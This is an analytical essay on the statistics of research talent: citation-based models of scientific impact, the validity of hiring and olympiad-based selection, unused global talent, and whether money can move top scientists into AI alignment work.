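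If every scientist drew papers from the same lottery, the only way to get a big hit would be to buy more tickets. The researchers tried this model first, and it failed, because physicists with similar numbers of papers differed too much in how often others cited them. So they gave each scientist *i* a fixed personal factor, *Q*, and wrote the impact of that scientist's paper α as

*c* = *Q*ᵢ × *p*ᵅ

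where *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that everyone shares. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of 10, 3.3 and 1.5. *Q* also stayed fairly steady. Among 823 physicists with at least fifty papers, the difference between the first and second halves of a career was no larger than chance would produce in 95% of cases.

In the fitted model, *Q* explains about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of a single paper's citations, and luck explains the rest. Over a long career, the luck mostly averages out. *Q* varies only moderately, with a σ of 0.46, and Daniel and Todd calculate that a researcher at the top 1 in 10,000 has a *Q* 5.5 times the median.

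The gap between researchers is much wider if only breakthroughs count. Few physicists ever write a paper that gets 250 citations within ten years. Under the fitted curves, a physicist with a *Q* of 10 writes one about every 120 papers, while a median physicist, with a *Q* of about 2.5, writes one about every 14,000. The first physicist averages four times as many citations per paper, but it would take more than 100 median physicists to produce papers that highly cited as often. Sinatra and colleagues make a similar point with a weaker comparison. Doubling the output of a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 adds about seven citations to their best paper, while doubling it at a *Q* of 10 adds more than fifty.

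This is the best quantitative argument for recruiting exceptional people to a problem that may need one great idea. But it depends on the far end of a fitted curve, and on the assumption that good and mediocre scientists draw equally promising projects. It also supports enhancement less than it may seem to. In the earlier invented example, people seven SDs above average in IQ were three and a half SDs above average in research ability. If *Q* measures that ability, their *Q* would be about five times the median, a level some living physicists already reach.

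*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same random timing in other creative fields and concluded that the model fitted them well, but Sinatra co-wrote it, so it is not an independent replication. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) disputes the interpretation of *Q* as hidden talent. It starts from an older model in which scientists choose a few papers at random, cite them, and copy some of those papers' references. Papers that already have citations then collect more, whatever their merit. The simple version of this model can't reproduce the persistent differences between physicists, but the paper argues that an upgraded version can, without assuming any hidden talent.

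A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which Daniel and Todd discuss, found that scientists' best papers cluster in short hot streaks. This contradicts the assumption that each paper is a separate draw, though the streaks begin at random points in a career. A funder who pays for one year of a scientist's time therefore takes a bigger risk than career averages suggest.

Sinatra and colleagues don't claim to know what determines *Q*. It could reflect ability, but also education, the employer, or the size of the field. Their main sample also excluded almost 99% of the physicists in the database, including everyone who left early. We can therefore use it to compare successful physicists with one another, but not with people who gave up or with alignment researchers who never had such a career.

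### Cumulative advantage and shared credit

Small differences in ability can grow into large differences in results. A student who publishes one good paper gets a better job, which brings grants and capable assistants, who help produce more papers. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Commenters on the Shockley post proposed it as an alternative to Shockley's hurdles, since it can also produce a lognormal curve. The post's author granted that this might be the true explanation but hoped it wasn't, because a researcher can work on the hurdles.

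It is hard to infer the cause of unequal output from the shape of its distribution. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort distributions of individual output into four categories and link each to its own generating process. Using these categories to identify the cause requires telling one skewed curve from another, which Daniel and Todd think real data seldom allow.

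Competition for attention also exaggerates differences between researchers. Readers of the forum post compared research with textbooks, where almost everyone buys the best one and the tenth-best sells hardly any copies, even if it is nearly as good. Scientists, too, tend to cite the same well-known paper. One reader doubted that a funder should pay much more for the best person just because that person gets 1,000 more citations, when the runner-up's work is probably not much worse. Daniel replied that an altruistic funder should care about results in the world, whether they come from talent, resources or luck. That is true, but it doesn't help a recruiter much, because a physicist who owes a high *Q* to a superb laboratory and a famous department would leave both behind when moving to alignment.

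Teamwork adds to the problem, because everybody on a paper usually gets full credit for it. A laboratory head who is named on fifty papers a year may have had little to do with most of them. *Productivity of a scientist*, a textbook chapter covering more than 53 million authors, reports that the number of papers published divided by the number of scientists has fallen over the past century, while the number of papers each scientist is named on has stayed about level. This means that papers now have more authors on average.

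Some evidence suggests that the inequality is not just an artefact of how credit is assigned. Daniel and Todd cite an analysis of papers in *Nature* that divided the citations among co-authors. Among scientists with roughly above-average totals, the top 1% still received an estimated 26% of the citations. Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with a method that gives co-authors unequal shares, and the model still fitted. They also found that the papers physicists published after their most-cited one attracted no more citations than those they published before it. If the Matthew effect were strong among established physicists, fame from the most-cited paper should have raised citations to the later ones. The effect may be stronger earlier, before the careers in this sample had properly begun.

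### What collaborators lose when a star dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied star scientists without relying on the stars' own citations. They tracked researchers who had written papers with any of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. The timing of a sudden death is unrelated to how the collaborators' work is going. The economists compared the collaborators' output before and after the death, giving more weight to papers in influential journals. Their control group was researchers who had written papers with similar stars who lived.

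After a star died, their collaborators' output fell by 5–8% on average and didn't recover. Collaborators whose research topics were close to the star's lost more, while working in the same place mattered less. This suggests that the star had been supplying ideas, not just equipment or influence at the university. For a star with fifty collaborators, the loss equals the output of two and a half to four average collaborators, on top of the star's own work.

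That is a substantial contribution that a citation count would leave out, but it is far too small to make a star worth hundreds of people. The estimate covers biomedical research, an established field with many experts in every speciality. Alignment has perhaps a few hundred researchers, so a star there would have fewer people to help but might be harder to replace. The effect of losing someone after decades of collaboration also doesn't show what a newcomer would add in the first year. The 5–8% also excludes any work that outsiders do because the star is gone.

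### How unequal are alignment researchers?

No comparable measurement seems to exist for alignment. Citation counts might measure the wrong thing. A 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on training AI systems from human preferences is cited very often, largely because companies later used the method to make chatbots useful. Researchers still argue over whether this did more for safety or for capabilities. Asking experts to rate one another's work would run into the disagreements that have made prizes so hard to design.

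In a field of 400 people, the top 1% is four people. Under the table's lognormal assumption, hiring four more who are equally good would raise the field's output by about 3% if σ is 0.5, 9% if it is 1, and 20% if it is 1.5. Hiring four average researchers would raise it by 1%. If progress in the field depends on a single theory, nearly all the credit may eventually go to one person, and these percentages would be much too low.

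They also assume that nobody's contribution is negative. Daniel and Todd note that the share held by the top 1% no longer has a simple meaning once some contributions cancel others. Someone trying to make AI systems safer could set the field back by making them more powerful, and an exceptionally able person could set it back further.

After their review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident than before that people's *expected* performance is extremely unequal. They still guessed that it often is in complex work whose results can spread widely, such as theorems or software, but considered this debatable. They advised people who are unsure to lean towards assuming large differences, but not to assume them outright. An example supports this advice. A funder who thinks σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 should expect someone from the top 1 in 1,000 to produce about 30 times the mean,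 which is the average of 5 times (if σ is 0.5) and 56 times (if σ is 1.5). That is about six times the lower figure and more than half the higher one. On those odds the $5 million fellow is worth hiring, as long as the funder can tell which researchers are in the top 1 in 1,000.

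## Can exceptional research ability be identified in advance?

A funder who offers someone $5 million a year needs a way to pick the right person. Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, which is the correlation between people's scores on the method and their later performance.

Suppose a recruiter picks people who score three SDs above average on a test. If the test has a validity of 0.3, their performance at work will average 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 SDs above the mean. If the validity is 0.5, it will average 1.5 SDs above. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because a very high score usually has several causes, only some of which help with the work. Someone at +3 probably has real ability, but may also have practised similar problems and made a few lucky guesses.

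Even a mediocre test narrows the search a great deal, though most of the people it picks out will not be exceptional at the work. With a validity of 0.5, about 4% of people who score three standard deviations above the mean on the test will perform at least that far above the mean at the work, roughly thirty times the share in the general population. With a validity of 0.3, about 1.4% will.

For the same reason, the person who scores highest on a test is seldom the best at the work. If 1,000 people apply and the test has a validity of 0.5, the top scorer has only about a 4% chance of also being the top performer. Each of the other 999 has a smaller chance, but there are so many of them that at least one nearly always performs better. A recruiter who accepted only test scores at least three standard deviations above the mean would miss about 94% of the people who could perform at that level.

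Validity also affects what a funder should pay. Assume, as before, that output is lognormal with spread σ. If the log of output has a correlation *r* with the test score, someone *z* SDs above average on the test has an expected output of exp(σ*rz* − σ²*r*²/2) times the mean. For someone at +3, this gives:

| Validity | Expected output if σ is 1 | Expected output if σ is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 times the mean | 3.5 times |
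| 0.5 | 4 times | 7 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 18 times |
| 1 | 12 times | 29 times |

Colbourn's fellow costs twenty times as much as an average researcher paid $250,000. A fellow who scores +3 is worth that cost only if σ is about 1.5 and the validity is above 0.84. A funder with a less valid method could look for people with even higher scores, but few tests can measure scores that high.

### What olympiad scores predict

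The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which teenagers attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (*Invisible Geniuses*, 2020) looked up the doctorates, publications, citations and honours of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Because they started from a list of teenagers, their sample includes those who later did nothing in mathematics. About 78% never earned a PhD in mathematics.

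Contestants scored 16 out of 42 on average, with a standard deviation of 11. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A score one standard deviation higher was therefore associated with about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted success better than points on the easy ones.

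Each extra point also raised the chance of a Fields Medal by 0.03 percentage points, a large effect given that only 0.2% of contestants ever won the medal. Agarwal and Gaule found that gold medallists at the olympiad were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with a PhD from one of the ten best mathematics departments. However, the comparison included only 145 gold medallists with a mathematics PhD, and only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal. If the Fields committee had chosen differently in a couple of cases, the ratio would have changed noticeably.

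Contestants' achievements also depended on where they came from. Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics PhD than those from rich countries with the same score, and about half as likely to take one at a top department. They wrote 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't establish the cause. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and their contestants may need a better-paid career. Some may also have trained harder for the contest, or entered it mainly to get into a good university, in which case the same score would reflect less ability or less interest in mathematics. Recruiters could use old olympiad results to find some of these people, whom they would overlook if they looked only at publications.

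The olympiad resembles research in pure mathematics more than it resembles alignment research, but it differs even from mathematical research. Every problem has a known solution, and contestants have a few hours to find it, alone and without books. They don't have to decide which problems are worth solving, the step that alignment researchers most need to get right.

### Children who did well on a test at 13

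The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed talented American children since the 1970s. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at about 13. Four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, and another 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. The group had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. These figures are far higher than one would expect from 1,650 people chosen at random, though about 96% of the group did not have tenure at a major research university.

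Choosing more strictly seems to work better. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before they were 13 with graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful. The childhood test had thus identified people about as promising as those the best departments chose a decade later using transcripts and references.

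*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviewed several decades of research on the idea that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold, and found little consistent support for it. Studies that appeared to find a threshold were often small, and they disagreed on where it was.

However, the relationship is weak across the whole population. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis in which cognitive test scores correlated only 0.19 with creative achievement in science. If that figure is right, people seven SDs above average in IQ would be only 1.3 SDs above average in scientific creativity, far less than the 3.5 SDs in the earlier invented example. The true correlation is probably higher, because the studies mostly relied on a questionnaire about people's own achievements and left out samples of gifted people. Still, anyone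 who wants to create better scientists by raising IQ should want a better estimate.

### Are young stars and adult stars the same people?

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, sport and chess, and found that outstanding young people and outstanding adults are mostly different people. In chess, for example, the world's ten best players under 14 and the ten best adults are nearly 90% different people.

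The figures for athletes illustrate what the 90% means. Of those who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as adults. Of the adults who competed internationally, 28% had done so as juniors. Only 12–13% of the athletes in either group were in both.

An overlap this small is compatible with good prediction. If early and adult performance were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.65, the top 1% at each stage would still be about 87% different people. The most extreme figure in the review is partly due to comparing groups of different sizes. Güllich and colleagues report that children in the top 1% for cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% for earnings are 99% different people. Since the second group is five times as large, they would be 80% different even if every one of the gifted children had reached the top 5% for earnings. Earnings are also a poor measure of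 research ability.

Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that early stars have much better odds. In countries with good records, the odds of becoming an international athlete were 49 times as high for those who had competed internationally as juniors. Most adult internationals had not done so, because more than 99% of all young athletes had not. The review and the study of precocious children are consistent on this point. A recruiter who approaches former prodigies will find an unusually high proportion of able people among them but will miss most able people.

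More surprisingly, among the very best, the highest achievers tended to start more slowly. At the start of the 28 years before their award or nomination, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry ranked lower in citations than 1,595 nominees who never won. German laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students than winners of the country's top national science award, and took longer to get their first professorship. Adult chess players who reached the world's top three had been weaker at 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth, although this comparison involves only 24 players. If early success does predict lower achievement among top performers, recruiters should be wary of prodigies.

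Critics quickly offered selection as another explanation. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) compared the result to the success of short players in today's NBA. Height helps in basketball, but a short man gets into the league only if he is extraordinarily good at everything else, so height can look useless or even harmful among professionals. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard's argument that the negative relationship among elite performers is the "mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes the same case with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time.

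If the relationship between early and adult performance is linear, selecting people by adult performance alone weakens it but doesn't reverse it. It can reverse if early performance also helps people get into the group being compared. A physicist might be nominated for a Nobel Prize partly because of a brilliant start, while one who started slowly would need a greater discovery to be nominated. Among nominees, the slow starters would win more often, even though a brilliant start is an advantage overall. Güllich and colleagues argue that regression to the mean and a narrow range of scores can't explain a negative relationship, but their argument doesn't rule out this kind of selection. Recruiters therefore have little reason to count having been a prodigy against a candidate.

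### Interviews, tests and track records

Employers have their own evidence on selection. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues recalculated the validities and found most of them to be lower:

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Expected performance at +3, on the 2022 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
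| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | +1.0 SD |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | +1.3 SD |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | +0.9 SD |

In a work sample, applicants do part of the job. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers using a fixed scheme.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because of a statistical correction. Employers never see how the people they rejected would have performed. If they hired by test score, their employees have similar scores, which makes the test look less useful than it was, so researchers scale the observed correlation up. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had scaled it up too far, because most studies tested existing employees who had not been hired using that test. Some specialists dispute the revision, and the right figures may lie in between.

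Universities have the same problem with the GRE, a standardised test for applicants to American graduate schools. Miller and colleagues concluded that GRE scores don't help predict which physics students will finish a PhD. Weissman (2020) objected in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* that their analysis contained several errors, including a form of selection bias. Departments usually admit applicants with low scores because they have other strengths, such as good research experience. The scores can therefore seem uninformative among admitted students even if they are useful for choosing among applicants.

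The hiring figures come mostly from studies of ordinary jobs that used supervisors' ratings to measure performance. They may not carry over to research, where it can take years to learn whether a project was worth doing. Still, a funder probably shouldn't rely on an informal chat, since Sackett and colleagues put the validity of unstructured interviews at only 0.19.

For established scientists, a track record is much more informative than a test. In the citation model of Sinatra and colleagues, the personal factor *Q* explains 18% of the variation in papers' success. That means a single paper's success has a correlation of √0.18, or 0.42, with its author's *Q*, the same figure as for a structured interview. With ten papers, the correlation rises to about 0.83. This favours Colbourn's approach of inviting people with long and distinguished records over recruiting students. But a record only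 shows how well someone does in their present field, and the model counts citations over ten years, which is a long time to wait for anyone worried about AGI.

### Who can recognise good alignment work?

All these methods assume that somebody can eventually tell who performed well, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can in alignment. In a version of his essay that MIRI last updated in May 2025, he argues that people in AI safety mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that if this gets them funding, they have little reason to try something harder and probably fail.

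In a forum debate about hiring Terence Tao, one participant defended a trial period, arguing that alignment researchers could tell from someone's early thoughts whether they had potential, just as English professors could tell whether a great mathematician had any talent for writing. The other side found it laughable that safety researchers might turn Tao down as a poor fit when nobody has ever aligned an AGI and the researchers disagree about how to do it. The comparison with writing does overstate how well alignment researchers can judge potential, because they have no finished solution to compare anything with, whereas English professors have read thousands of good books.

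Both sides could be partly right, because a trial can predict expert opinion well and real progress badly. Suppose that ratings after a trial correlate at 0.6 with the ratings experts give the same person five years later, and that those later ratings correlate at 0.5 with real progress. If the trial is related to progress only through what the experts can see, its correlation with progress is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Someone who scored 3 SDs above average in the trial would then be expected to be only 0.9 SDs above average at making progress. Yudkowsky in effect puts the second correlation near zero, which would make any trial useless.

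Yudkowsky's claim is too pessimistic for much of the work. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, and other teams can repeat an experiment or an interpretability test, so a trial built from tasks like these would identify people who are good at them. His claim is more plausible for choosing a research direction, where experts rely mostly on their own judgement and where an exceptional person might matter most.

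Some training programmes already select people through something close to a trial. MATS, based in Berkeley, places newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. One of its mentors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, has asked applicants to spend ten to twenty hours on a small interpretability problem and write up what they found. The most promising then do several weeks of exploratory research, and he chooses a handful of them to supervise for the rest of the programme. Both stages are work samples, so applicants don't need prizes or famous employers. This method would work less well for a mathematician with no background in AI, who may need more than a few weeks to catch up.

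MATS reports that roughly four in five of its earlier alumni now work in AI safety. This suggests its mentors are good at finding people who want to do this work and whom employers will hire, but it is weaker evidence that they can find the people who will do it best. Employers may hire alumni partly because MATS chose them, and the figure has no comparison group. To estimate how well its selection process predicts research quality, MATS would have to score every applicant, follow both the accepted and the rejected, and have people who don't know the scores judge their later research.

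Trials also take up the time of experienced researchers, whom the field can least spare. If a mentor spends 20 hours advising and assessing each candidate, fifty trials take 1,000 hours, or half a year of one researcher's work. That time costs much less than a single $5 million fellowship, but only a few hundred people could act as mentors, and many of them are already training students.

A funder could test expert judgement fairly cheaply by asking several alignment researchers with different views to rate the same fifty anonymised trial reports without consulting one another. If their ratings hardly agreed, the funder could not rely on any single expert's rating, even if one of them happened to be right. Close agreement would be more encouraging, but experts who learned the subject from the same few people may share the same mistakes.

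## How much exceptional talent is going unused?

On the normal curve, about 260,000 of the 8.2 billion people alive are more than four standard deviations above average. Alignment has perhaps 400 researchers. Even if all of them were above that level, which nobody has tested, the field would employ one in 650 of the people who are.

Some of the other 649 are children or retirees. About 4.7 billion people are between 20 and 64, so roughly 150,000 people of working age are above four SDs, 1,300 are above five, and 5 are above six. Some of them have famous careers, which a recruiter would have to persuade them to leave. Others never went to a good school, or never met anyone who did research for a living.

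### How far to trust the count

Because IQ tests can't measure such high scores reliably, these counts come from extending a curve fitted to ordinary scores, and small errors in the curve make a huge difference at the far end:

| SDs above average | Normal curve | Spread 10% wider | Spread 10% narrower | Average half an SD lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 260,000 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 28,000 |
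| 5 | 2,400 | 23,000 | 110 | 160 |
| 6 | 8 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last column matters because test makers mostly set their scales in rich countries, where children are healthier and stay at school longer. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of education and intelligence and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points. About 740 million adults cannot read. If potential at birth is the same everywhere, around 23,000 of them would have been above four SDs with a better childhood, but most will not reach that level now.

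The shape of the curve is also uncertain. A normal curve appears when many small influences add up. More people score at the bottom of the IQ scale than the curve predicts, because a single mutation or injury can lower a score greatly. It is unknown whether there is a similar excess at the top.

These doubts make the bottom row nearly useless. The top row is more useful, because even its lowest figure is 70 times the number of alignment researchers.

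### The lost Einsteins

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Chetty, Bell and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to measure wasted talent. It linked patent records to tax and school records to follow more than a million inventors from birth, counting anyone who had filed a patent as an inventor.

Children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. White children were three times as likely as black children. Women made up about 18% of the inventors born in 1980.

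The economists also had mathematics scores from about age eight for children in New York City. High scorers were much more likely to become inventors, but mostly if their parents were well off. Differences in these scores accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention between rich and poor, and for almost none of the gap between men and women. Scores from later school years accounted for more of the income gap, perhaps because poorer children had fallen behind by then.

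The economists' explanation is exposure. Children whose families moved to places with many inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves, especially if they moved young. They also tended to patent in the technologies common where they grew up. Among adults living in Boston, for example, those raised in Silicon Valley leaned towards computers and those raised in Minneapolis towards medical devices, an industry based there. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women nearby did, but male inventors had no such effect on them. It is hard to see how better schools or inherited ability would steer a child towards one narrow class of patents, though either could explain why some children invent more.

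Chetty and colleagues calculated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented as often as white men from the richest fifth of families. They used the term "lost Einsteins" for the missing inventors who would have made important discoveries.

Four times is an upper limit, because it holds only if every gap between groups is due to circumstances that somebody could change and new inventors would not crowd out existing ones. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion et al., 2017) used IQ scores from the Finnish army's tests of conscripts. It found that parental income mattered much less to whether a man became an inventor after controlling for his IQ and his parents' education. This suggests that the American study's mathematics test at age eight misses some real differences in ability. It doesn't refute that study,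 though, because a conscript's score at about 20 partly reflects his upbringing.

A patent is also far from a breakthrough, but the people missing from invention probably include stars in the usual proportion. If obstacles stopped only mediocre candidates, and people capable of great work became scientists regardless, then the few women and poor children who became inventors should be better than other inventors on average. Chetty and colleagues found instead that these inventors' patents were about as highly cited as others', and that disadvantaged groups were as scarce among the most-cited inventors as among inventors generally. But "most-cited" here means the top 5%, or some 50,000 people out of a million, so the study provides no evidence about people as rare as Einstein.

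Exposure seems especially important for alignment. Most alignment researchers live around San Francisco or London, so a gifted teenager in Dhaka or Lagos is very unlikely to meet one. If children tend to enter the fields they see around them, alignment is missing nearly all the gifted teenagers in places like these. An online course may not be much of a substitute for a neighbour or relative who works in the field.

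### Mathematicians who move and mathematicians who stay

Talented people who do enter research may still work in places that make poor use of their talent. Olympiad contestants from poor countries later publish less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, and migration might close part of that gap. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, looked up where 2,200 medallists from the 1981–2000 olympiads were working in 2016. They compared medallists from the same country with the same score, adjusting for the year they competed.

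Those who had moved to the United States had about 5.2 times the output of those who stayed at home, when each mathematics paper is weighted by its citations. Those who had moved to Britain had 2.8 times the output, and those who had gone elsewhere 3.2 times. About 0.8% of those who stayed at home had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a considerable honour, compared with roughly 6% of those who moved to the United States.

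The paper's abstract makes the American advantage sound larger, describing migrants to the United States as "up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries". In the results, the sixfold figure compares migrants to the United States with people who stayed in their home countries. They had about 1.6 times as many citations as migrants to countries other than Britain.

The gap between movers and stayers is probably smaller than it looks. The economists could trace only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed at home. Working researchers are easy to find online, so the untraced medallists probably published little and lowered the average for stayers. This is less worrying because *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), the published version, reports that most of the gap comes from academics in the United States producing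 more than academics at home, and less of it from differences in who becomes an academic. Another problem is that American universities choose whom to hire. They know far more about a 30-year-old mathematician than an olympiad score from the age of 18, and they presumably take the better ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed 610 recent contestants. Among those from developing countries, 66% wanted to take their first degree in the United States, but only 25% did. Money was the main obstacle. Of the contestants from developing countries who hadn't applied to American universities, 57% cited tuition or living costs as a very important reason. Only 11–15% cited the immigration climate, whether or not they came from a developing country. When offered hypothetical choices, such as Stanford without funding or Carnegie Mellon with it, contestants from developing countries were 27 percentage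 points more likely to take the funded place.

The economists estimated that if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so, each future cohort of contestants would produce 42% more science. Their calculation mistakenly treats migrants to the United States as 4.2 times as productive as stayers, when the regression implies 5.2 times, and it contains the same error for other migrants. Correcting both errors raises the estimate only to 44%. The 2023 version gives "up to 50%". If moving causes only half of the measured productivity gap between migrants and stayers, the gain falls to about 29%.

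That would still be cheap. About 570 teenagers compete each year, and the American share would rise from 15% to 41%, or by about 150 students. Their degrees would cost $53 million per cohort at $90,000 a year for four years, about as much as ten of Colbourn's fellowships. But the extra output would be mostly mathematics, and nothing in the study suggests that these students would choose alignment.

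### Programmes that look for talent

Philanthropists have tried several ways to find such people. The Atlas Fellowship, which had ties to the effective altruism community, offered $50,000 scholarships to 100 secondary school students from anywhere in the world, along with a summer programme on reasoning and global problems. The scholarships alone would have cost $5 million, as much as one Colbourn fellow for a year. Open Philanthropy's *Atlas Fellowship* lists three grants totalling $8.8 million, and FTX's charitable fund gave another $5 million.

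In 2022 Atlas ran five 11-day programmes for 106 students, according to *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a profile by Impala, a company that collects data on non-profits. Four were in Berkeley and one was in Britain. Some fellows reportedly doubted that schoolchildren needed $50,000. Atlas stopped running the fellowship in November 2023, explaining that funding conditions had changed, that the programmes had achieved less than expected, and that some staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves. A student who was 17 in the summer of 2022 is 21 now, so it is too early to judge Atlas by its students' research.

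Rise, a programme of Schmidt Futures and the Rhodes Trust, began choosing 100 winners a year from applicants aged 15 to 17 around the world. It promised them scholarships, mentors and support later in life. Eric and Wendy Schmidt made it the centrepiece of a $1 billion commitment to finding talent. Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen started at George Mason University in 2018, has a much simpler selection process. Applicants write a short proposal, and Cowen decides quickly, largely on his own judgement. The grants are often small. It has branches for India, and for Africa and the Caribbean. Agarwal helped found the Global Talent Fund, which directly addresses the survey's main finding by helping olympiad medallists pay for leading universities.

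None of these programmes seems to have published a comparison of its winners with similar applicants it rejected. Many winners have done impressive things, but impressive teenagers often do so even without a grant.

Within AI safety, ILINA in Nairobi and WhiteBox Research in Manila train local researchers, and ML4Good, which began in France, has run short courses in several countries. These programs are small and too new for anyone to know whether they have found an exceptional researcher. Arkose instead contacted experienced machine learning professionals who might move into AI safety. *Arkose is closing* reports that staff held individual calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and that 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. Only 52% of participants gave feedback straight after the call, so the 78% may describe the more enthusiastic ones. Arkose closed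 because no major funder would pay for it to continue.

Arkose and Atlas both closed at least partly because of funding, so sponsors may be scarcer than talent. AI safety programmes don't lack applicants either. Short fellowships will probably train more than 2,000 people in 2026, and the most popular ones receive thousands of applications for each round. Another thousand gifted students would also worsen the shortage of mentors.

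Much of the world's talent is also less hidden than "neglected" implies. About 13 million students take China's university entrance examination each year, and more than a million take India's engineering entrance examination. Local universities and employers know who the top scorers are. Talented people who go unnoticed are more likely to live in countries without such examinations, or to have left school before taking one.

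### Could a search replace enhancement?

Searching for talented people is much faster than creating them. About 130 million people turn 17 each year, and if ability is normally distributed, about 4,100 of them are more than four standard deviations above the mean. A 17-year-old found this year could finish a degree and begin research around 2031, about two decades before a child conceived now could. A 25-year-old programmer could begin within a year or two. A search also needs no new science, and a scholarship helps the student even if alignment turns out to be easy.

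Advocates of enhancement can reply that a search finds only people who already exist. The normal curve strengthens this reply. Suppose that only a fifth of the world's population has had a fair chance to develop its abilities. Giving everyone else the same chance would multiply the number of very able people by five but barely raise the level of the very best. On a normal curve, the ablest person among 1.6 billion should be about 6.1 SDs above average, and the ablest among 8.2 billion about 6.3, a difference of roughly four IQ points. A perfect search would therefore find many more people like today's best scientists but hardly anyone clearly better, though alignment may not need anyone better.

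The reply assumes that IQ tests measure the ability in short supply. If research ability instead had the earlier invented correlation of 0.5 with IQ, people at seven SDs in IQ would average 3.5 in research ability. The 260,000 living people above four SDs in IQ would average only 2.1, but about 14,000 of them would be above 3.5. That is 35 times the number of people now working on alignment, and each would be at least as good at research as the average person enhancement is meant to create.

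A higher correlation would favour enhancement. At 0.8, the people at seven SDs would average 5.6 SDs in research ability, which almost nobody alive would match. Even at 0.5, a recruiter could hardly use an IQ test to pick out the 14,000, because they differ from the other 246,000 mainly in qualities the test does not measure. Finding them would require trying out a very large number of people on research work.

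## Can money change what top scientists work on?

Exceptional researchers usually have careers in other subjects by the time a funder finds them. Yudkowsky's advisers told him that money can't get people of Tao's rank to work on problems that don't interest them. Economists have not tested this on Fields medallists, but they have studied biomedical scientists, whose largest American funder regularly offers them money to change topic.

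### Putting a price on a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs open competitions in which scientists can propose almost anything within its broad mission. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Some of these calls begin with a request from Congress, and NIH staff design others to cover topics on which the agency has no active grants.

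The economist Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the calls to work out what scientists charge for changing direction. He first needed a measure of distance, so he compared the wording of each call with the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers. His algorithm scores two texts *a* and *b* by adding up, over all topics *j*,

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

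where *w*(*j*, *a*) is the weight of topic *j* in text *a*. A topic gets a large weight if the text mentions it often and few other texts mention it at all. Two papers about Zika in monkeys would therefore score much higher than two that share only the word "cell".

Myers then paired every scientist with every call, which gave him 20.2 million pairs. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800. He modelled the chance of applying as

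chance = constant + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × expected rivals

where the purse is the money set aside for the call. The last term matters because a large purse attracts rivals, who put other applicants off and so disguise the appeal of the money. When Myers left it out, the estimated effect of the purse fell by about two-fifths. He couldn't observe how many rivals each scientist expected. Instead he predicted everyone's chance of applying from similarity and purse, and added up the chances of all the others.

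The ratio σ/φ measures how much extra money a scientist wants for moving further from their past work, meaning the increase in purse that would exactly restore their chance of applying. In Myers's appendix, a one-standard-deviation increase in a call's similarity to a scientist's past work raises the chance of applying by about 17 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the purse raises it by about 4 in 10,000.

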